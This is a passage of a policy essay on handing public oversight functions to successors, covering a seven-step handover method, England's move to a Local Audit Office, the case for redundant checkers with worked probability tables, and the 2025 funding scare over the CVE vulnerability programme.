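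## How to withdraw from a function without losing it

Other bodies could have taken over most of what the Audit Commission and the Cyber Safety Review Board did, if someone had prepared them for it, though nobody else could have kept Anthropic's promise. Preparation is easiest while the old supplier still has its staff, files and powers. A supplier that means to stop, and whoever will take over the work, can follow seven steps: decide what is still needed, name one successor, give notice, transfer the means of doing the job, have both suppliers do it for a time, set a test for whether the handover has worked, and keep the option of reversing it.

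### Before the old supplier stops

The departing supplier should start by listing everything it does, including work that no job description mentions, and asking what harm each item prevents and who else prevents it. Some items won't need a successor. Greene, for example, thought industry already knew the Lapsus$ hackers well without the board's review. The list is most useful for work that is easy to overlook, such as leading the audit system as a whole, which nobody did at first after the Audit Commission closed.

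Each function that is still needed should go to one named successor that has agreed to take it. If several candidates could do the job, each may wait for another, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Splitting responsibility between them has a similar effect. The LGA, the councils' association, says that when a problem arose over how English councils should value infrastructure assets, no single body could settle it or issue guidance that others would follow, and this added a great deal to the audit backlog.

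Notice should be long enough for the successor to hire and train people before its first case. The two agencies that took over thrift supervision in 2011 had a year's notice. The members of the Cyber Safety Review Board lost their posts partway through an inquiry that nobody is known to have finished. During a long notice period, however, the staff with the best prospects may leave first, which makes the old supplier worse at a job it is still responsible for. A guaranteed post with the successor, or a bonus for staying until the last day, reduces that risk.

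### What has to move

A successor needs data, staff, money and legal powers, and a handover can leave out any of them. Climate Central got the weather disaster database's lead scientist but not all of its data. The Dallas office got legal authority over the thrifts but few of the people who had supervised them. England's first new audit contracts paid too little, and METR and Redwood had no power to demand OpenAI's records.

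Work on legal powers should begin first. They usually take longest because only a legislature can grant most of them. Transferring data can also take longer than expected, because the old supplier may need firms' consent to pass on information they gave in confidence. Without that information, a successor will struggle to tell a new fault from an old one that has come back.

### Two suppliers for one cycle

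For one normal cycle of work, the old and new suppliers should separately examine some of the same cases, while the old one remains responsible for the result. Without an overlap, the work can nearly stop, as thrift supervision did in Dallas. Even a fully staffed successor may have weaknesses that only a comparison of the two suppliers' work would reveal.

Suppose both suppliers inspect the same 100 factories. The old one finds serious faults in 20 and the successor finds them in 19, with 15 factories on both lists. Between them they have found 24. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many they both missed, by a method that ecologists use to count fish:

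1. The successor found 15 of the old supplier's 20 factories, or 75 percent.
2. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 19 factories are 75 percent of all those with serious faults.
3. The total is therefore about 25, and one or so escaped both suppliers.

By the same reasoning, the old supplier finds about 79 percent (15 of 19), so the successor is nearly as good. The estimate of missed factories will be too low if both suppliers tend to overlook the same kinds of fault.

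### The test and the way back

Before the transfer, the two sides should agree on what would count as success and record figures from a normal year under the old supplier. Someone other than the successor should do the measuring. The measure also has to reflect how much protection the function provides. A count of published council accounts doesn't do this if it includes accounts on which the auditor disclaimed an opinion.

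Finally, the departing supplier, or the government behind it, should keep the power to take the function back and say in advance what would trigger that. Six months without a completed case might be one trigger. The FAA could stop Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates because it had delegated that power without giving it up. Taking a function back also requires staff, such as those other regional banks lent to Dallas. If the harm would be irreversible, the trigger has to be an early sign of trouble, such as a missed inspection, rather than an accident.

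### England's transition plan

The UK government is moving the scattered parts of English local audit into the new Local Audit Office. Its transition plan is MHCLG's *Implementing the new local audit system* (2025). The main transfers are as follows.

| Function | Old supplier | Planned transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseeing audit quality and the registration of auditors | Financial Reporting Council | Autumn 2026 |
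| Keeping the code that auditors follow | National Audit Office | Autumn or winter 2026/27 |
| Appointing auditors, setting fees and managing contracts | PSAA | Spring 2027 |
| Overseeing the backstop dates | MHCLG | Spring 2027 |
| Appointing auditors for parish councils and other small bodies | Smaller Authorities Audit Appointments | Undecided |

The order is sensible because the auditors' contracts, which councils could least do without, move near the end, after the January 2027 deadline for the 2025/26 accounts. Those contracts now run until 2030, so councils will not get new audit firms and a new body managing the contracts at the same time. The existing code also stays in force until the office updates it.

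Parliament first had to pass a law creating the office, and that law received royal assent on 29 April 2026, according to Poole and De Nictolis (2026), in *The English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026*. Staff are due to transfer with their functions between autumn 2026 and spring 2027, with their existing terms of employment protected, and PSAA's staff will move with its contracts. Bill Butler, the office's first chair, was chairing PSAA when ministers chose him, as Eichler (2026) reported in *Government names preferred candidate to chair new Local Audit Office*. He brings useful experience, but the office will also have to judge arrangements that PSAA made.

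The plan has no section on risks, but MHCLG acknowledges several in passing:

- The office will lack the capacity to do everything at first, so some functions must wait.
- The dates depend on when Parliament passes the law.
- The office will both appoint auditors and regulate them, so it must keep the two roles apart to avoid a conflict of interest.
- The country has too few local auditors, and ministers have not decided whether public auditors will work inside the office or for a separate body.

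The plan does not cover what would happen if many staff declined to transfer or if the office were not ready by spring 2027. Money was not fully settled either. On 30 November 2026, the day before the office launched, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government began consulting on what to do with any surplus PSAA holds.

Of the seven steps, the plan does well on naming a successor, giving notice, and transferring staff and powers, but is weaker on the last three. The office and PSAA will overlap for a few months, but only PSAA will appoint auditors until the switch, so nobody can compare their work. The milestones are events, such as choosing a chief executive, and all of them could happen on time while auditors were still disclaiming nearly half of their opinions. Ministers can give the office general directions, but they won't be able to return the work to PSAA once its staff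 and contracts have moved.

MHCLG is more cautious about small bodies, and will consider moving their auditor appointments only after the office has shown that it can handle more work. The LGA agrees that the office should deal with the councils' problems first, and warns that "structural change on its own will not be enough", because reorganising the system does not by itself produce more auditors.

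### The case for keeping two

Even after a careful handover, the public depends on one supplier, which may itself fail or withdraw. *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, a 1969 essay by the American political scientist Martin Landau, argues against treating overlap between public agencies as waste. It draws on the engineering of backup systems, where each extra part makes total failure much less likely as long as the parts fail independently.

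Suppose each of two checks misses 10 percent of dangerous faults. If the misses are independent, both checks miss the same fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 percent, of the time. Of 1,000 dangerous faults, one check alone lets through 100, and the two together let through 10.

Real checks are seldom so independent. Two testers may have the same funder or rely on the same company for access, and a problem at the source then affects both. Let *s* be the chance that a shared cause makes both checks miss a fault, and let *u* be the chance that a check misses it for reasons of its own when the shared cause is absent. Each check then misses a fault with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*u*, and both miss it with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*u*². If each check still misses 10 percent overall, the results are:

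| Chance of a shared failure (*s*) | Chance that both checks miss a fault | Faults missed per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1% | 1.8% | 18 |
| 2% | 2.7% | 27 |
| 5% | 5.3% | 53 |
| 10% | 10.0% | 100 |

Adding more checks of the same kind helps little. When *s* is 5 percent, a third check only cuts the misses from 5.3 to 5.0 percent, because the shared cause makes all three fail together. Giving the second checker its own funder and legal right of access would be better. If that reduced *s* to 1 percent, two checks would miss only 1.8 percent.

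Clopton, a legal scholar, applies similar reasoning to law enforcement in *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement*. Many US laws let both public agencies and private parties enforce them, although American courts and scholars tend to regard duplicate lawsuits as costly and unfair. Clopton argues that this overlap can reduce errors, add resources and information, and let enforcers monitor one another, if the enforcers differ enough. For example, an agency might drop a good case because it lacks staff, while a private lawyer might ignore one because it would pay little. Overlap can also help when the first enforcer settles for too little, because the second can still sue. Clopton would deduct earlier damages from later ones so that a defendant does not pay twice for the same harm.

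Very different enforcers can share a weakness. Without the SEC's investigation of Under Armour, for example, public and private enforcement might both have failed because they lacked the same evidence.

### What a second supplier costs

Duplication is expensive for what it adds. In the example, the first check stops 900 of 1,000 faults, while the second costs about as much and stops at most another 90. That may be worth the money for airliners but not for café menus. A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker independently rejects 5 percent of safe products, together they reject almost 10 percent.

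Having two suppliers can also blur responsibility, as happened when six bodies oversaw English local audit. It stays clear who is responsible for a gap if one body answers for the whole function and the other rechecks a sample. This arrangement is also consistent with the advice to name one successor.

Mutual reliance is harder to detect. A checker that knows about a second one may take less care. If each relaxes until it misses 32 percent of faults, together they miss about 10 percent (0.32 × 0.32), as many as one careful checker would miss alone. Something like this happened with the 737 MAX, when regulators in Europe and Canada accepted most of the FAA's findings. Each checker should examine some cases in full before it sees the other's results.

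### One day's notice for the CVE catalogue

In April 2025, users of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, one of the world's main cybersecurity resources, learned how much they relied on a single supplier. The programme has catalogued software flaws since 1999, giving each an identifier so that software makers, security companies and hospital technicians can be sure they mean the same flaw. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the programme under a government contract, and CISA sponsors it.

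On Tuesday 15 April, MITRE told the programme's board that the contract would expire the next day. MITRE expected a break in service to damage national vulnerability databases, security products and the response to attacks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *MITRE-backed cyber vulnerability program to lose funding Wednesday* (2025). The nearly 275,000 existing records would have remained available on GitHub, but nobody would have added new ones, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. Socket's *CISA extends MITRE contract* (2025) reported that CISA extended the contract by 11 months, to March 2026, hours before it expired.

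MITRE and CISA gave different accounts of the cause. MITRE said that it had "identified incremental funding", in a statement reproduced in Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, Hartman, a CISA official, denied that there had been any funding issue and blamed contract administration. Either way, users had about a day to prepare for the loss of new entries.

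Several alternatives appeared almost at once:

- Some members of the CVE board announced a nonprofit CVE Foundation to protect the programme's independence, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* reported.
- Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched GCVE, a decentralised way of identifying flaws, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*.
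- The EU's cybersecurity agency launched a vulnerability database, and private firms reserved blocks of CVE identifiers. daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* attributes both to the scare, but EU law had called for the database since 2022, so the scare can at most have sped it up.

The original programme has had steadier funding since the scare. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract to remove the March 2026 expiry, and cites sources who said the programme seemed to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. Outsiders cannot easily confirm how secure this funding is, since even the CVE board has not seen the contract, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*.

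Members of Congress want to put the programme on a firmer basis by writing CISA's role into the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). A House committee cleared an amendment on the programme for debate on 29 June (runZero, 2026). The change was still a proposal in August, when CISA officials warned against rules so rigid that the programme couldn't adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

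CISA shows no sign of handing the CVE Program to a successor. One of its officials wrote a post called *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, and SecurityWeek reported that the agency opposes privatising the programme. A blogger claims in Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* that the CVE Foundation has more than enough money lined up to take over. Even if that is true, the foundation would be only a potential successor, and its entry should read "announced, nothing supplied".

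### Backup or duplicate lists

The scare did more to secure the existing supplier than to create a new one. The programme still depends on one government for its money, so a backup would need different funding to avoid failing for the same reason.

Copies on GitHub would preserve the old records, but new flaws need identifiers that everyone recognises. Hartman counted 453 organisations that can assign CVE numbers, so much of the work is already spread out, but they still assign them within a programme that MITRE runs. Reserved blocks of numbers would help only briefly. The programme had published more than 67,000 entries in 2026 by mid-September, according to IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), or about 260 a day. At that rate, a block of 1,000 would last about four days.

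Rival lists could make matters worse. Lyons reported that Casey Ellis, who founded the security company Bugcrowd, warned of "split-standards" that would defeat the purpose of having one identifier for each flaw. Giving a known flaw a second name does not uncover new flaws, as a second safety inspector might. A technician who sees two names may waste time on a flaw that is already fixed, or assume that a new warning refers to an old problem. A rival list that copies its entries from CVE will also go out of date as soon as CVE stops.

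The European systems would be a real backup if they could take over the day MITRE stopped and issue identifiers that existing security products accept. An annual rehearsal could test this. So far, the evidence shows extra lists more than a tested replacement, though their builders have gained skills and contacts that would shorten a future gap.

Continued funding is also weak evidence of quality. In September 2026, CISA published a plan to make CVE entries more reliable, but experts complained that the agency had not released baseline figures (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Without those figures, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the entries improve. NIST used to add details such as severity ratings to CVE entries, but decided to stop doing so for most of them as their number surged, according to Socket. Another catalogue of identifiers would not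 replace those details.
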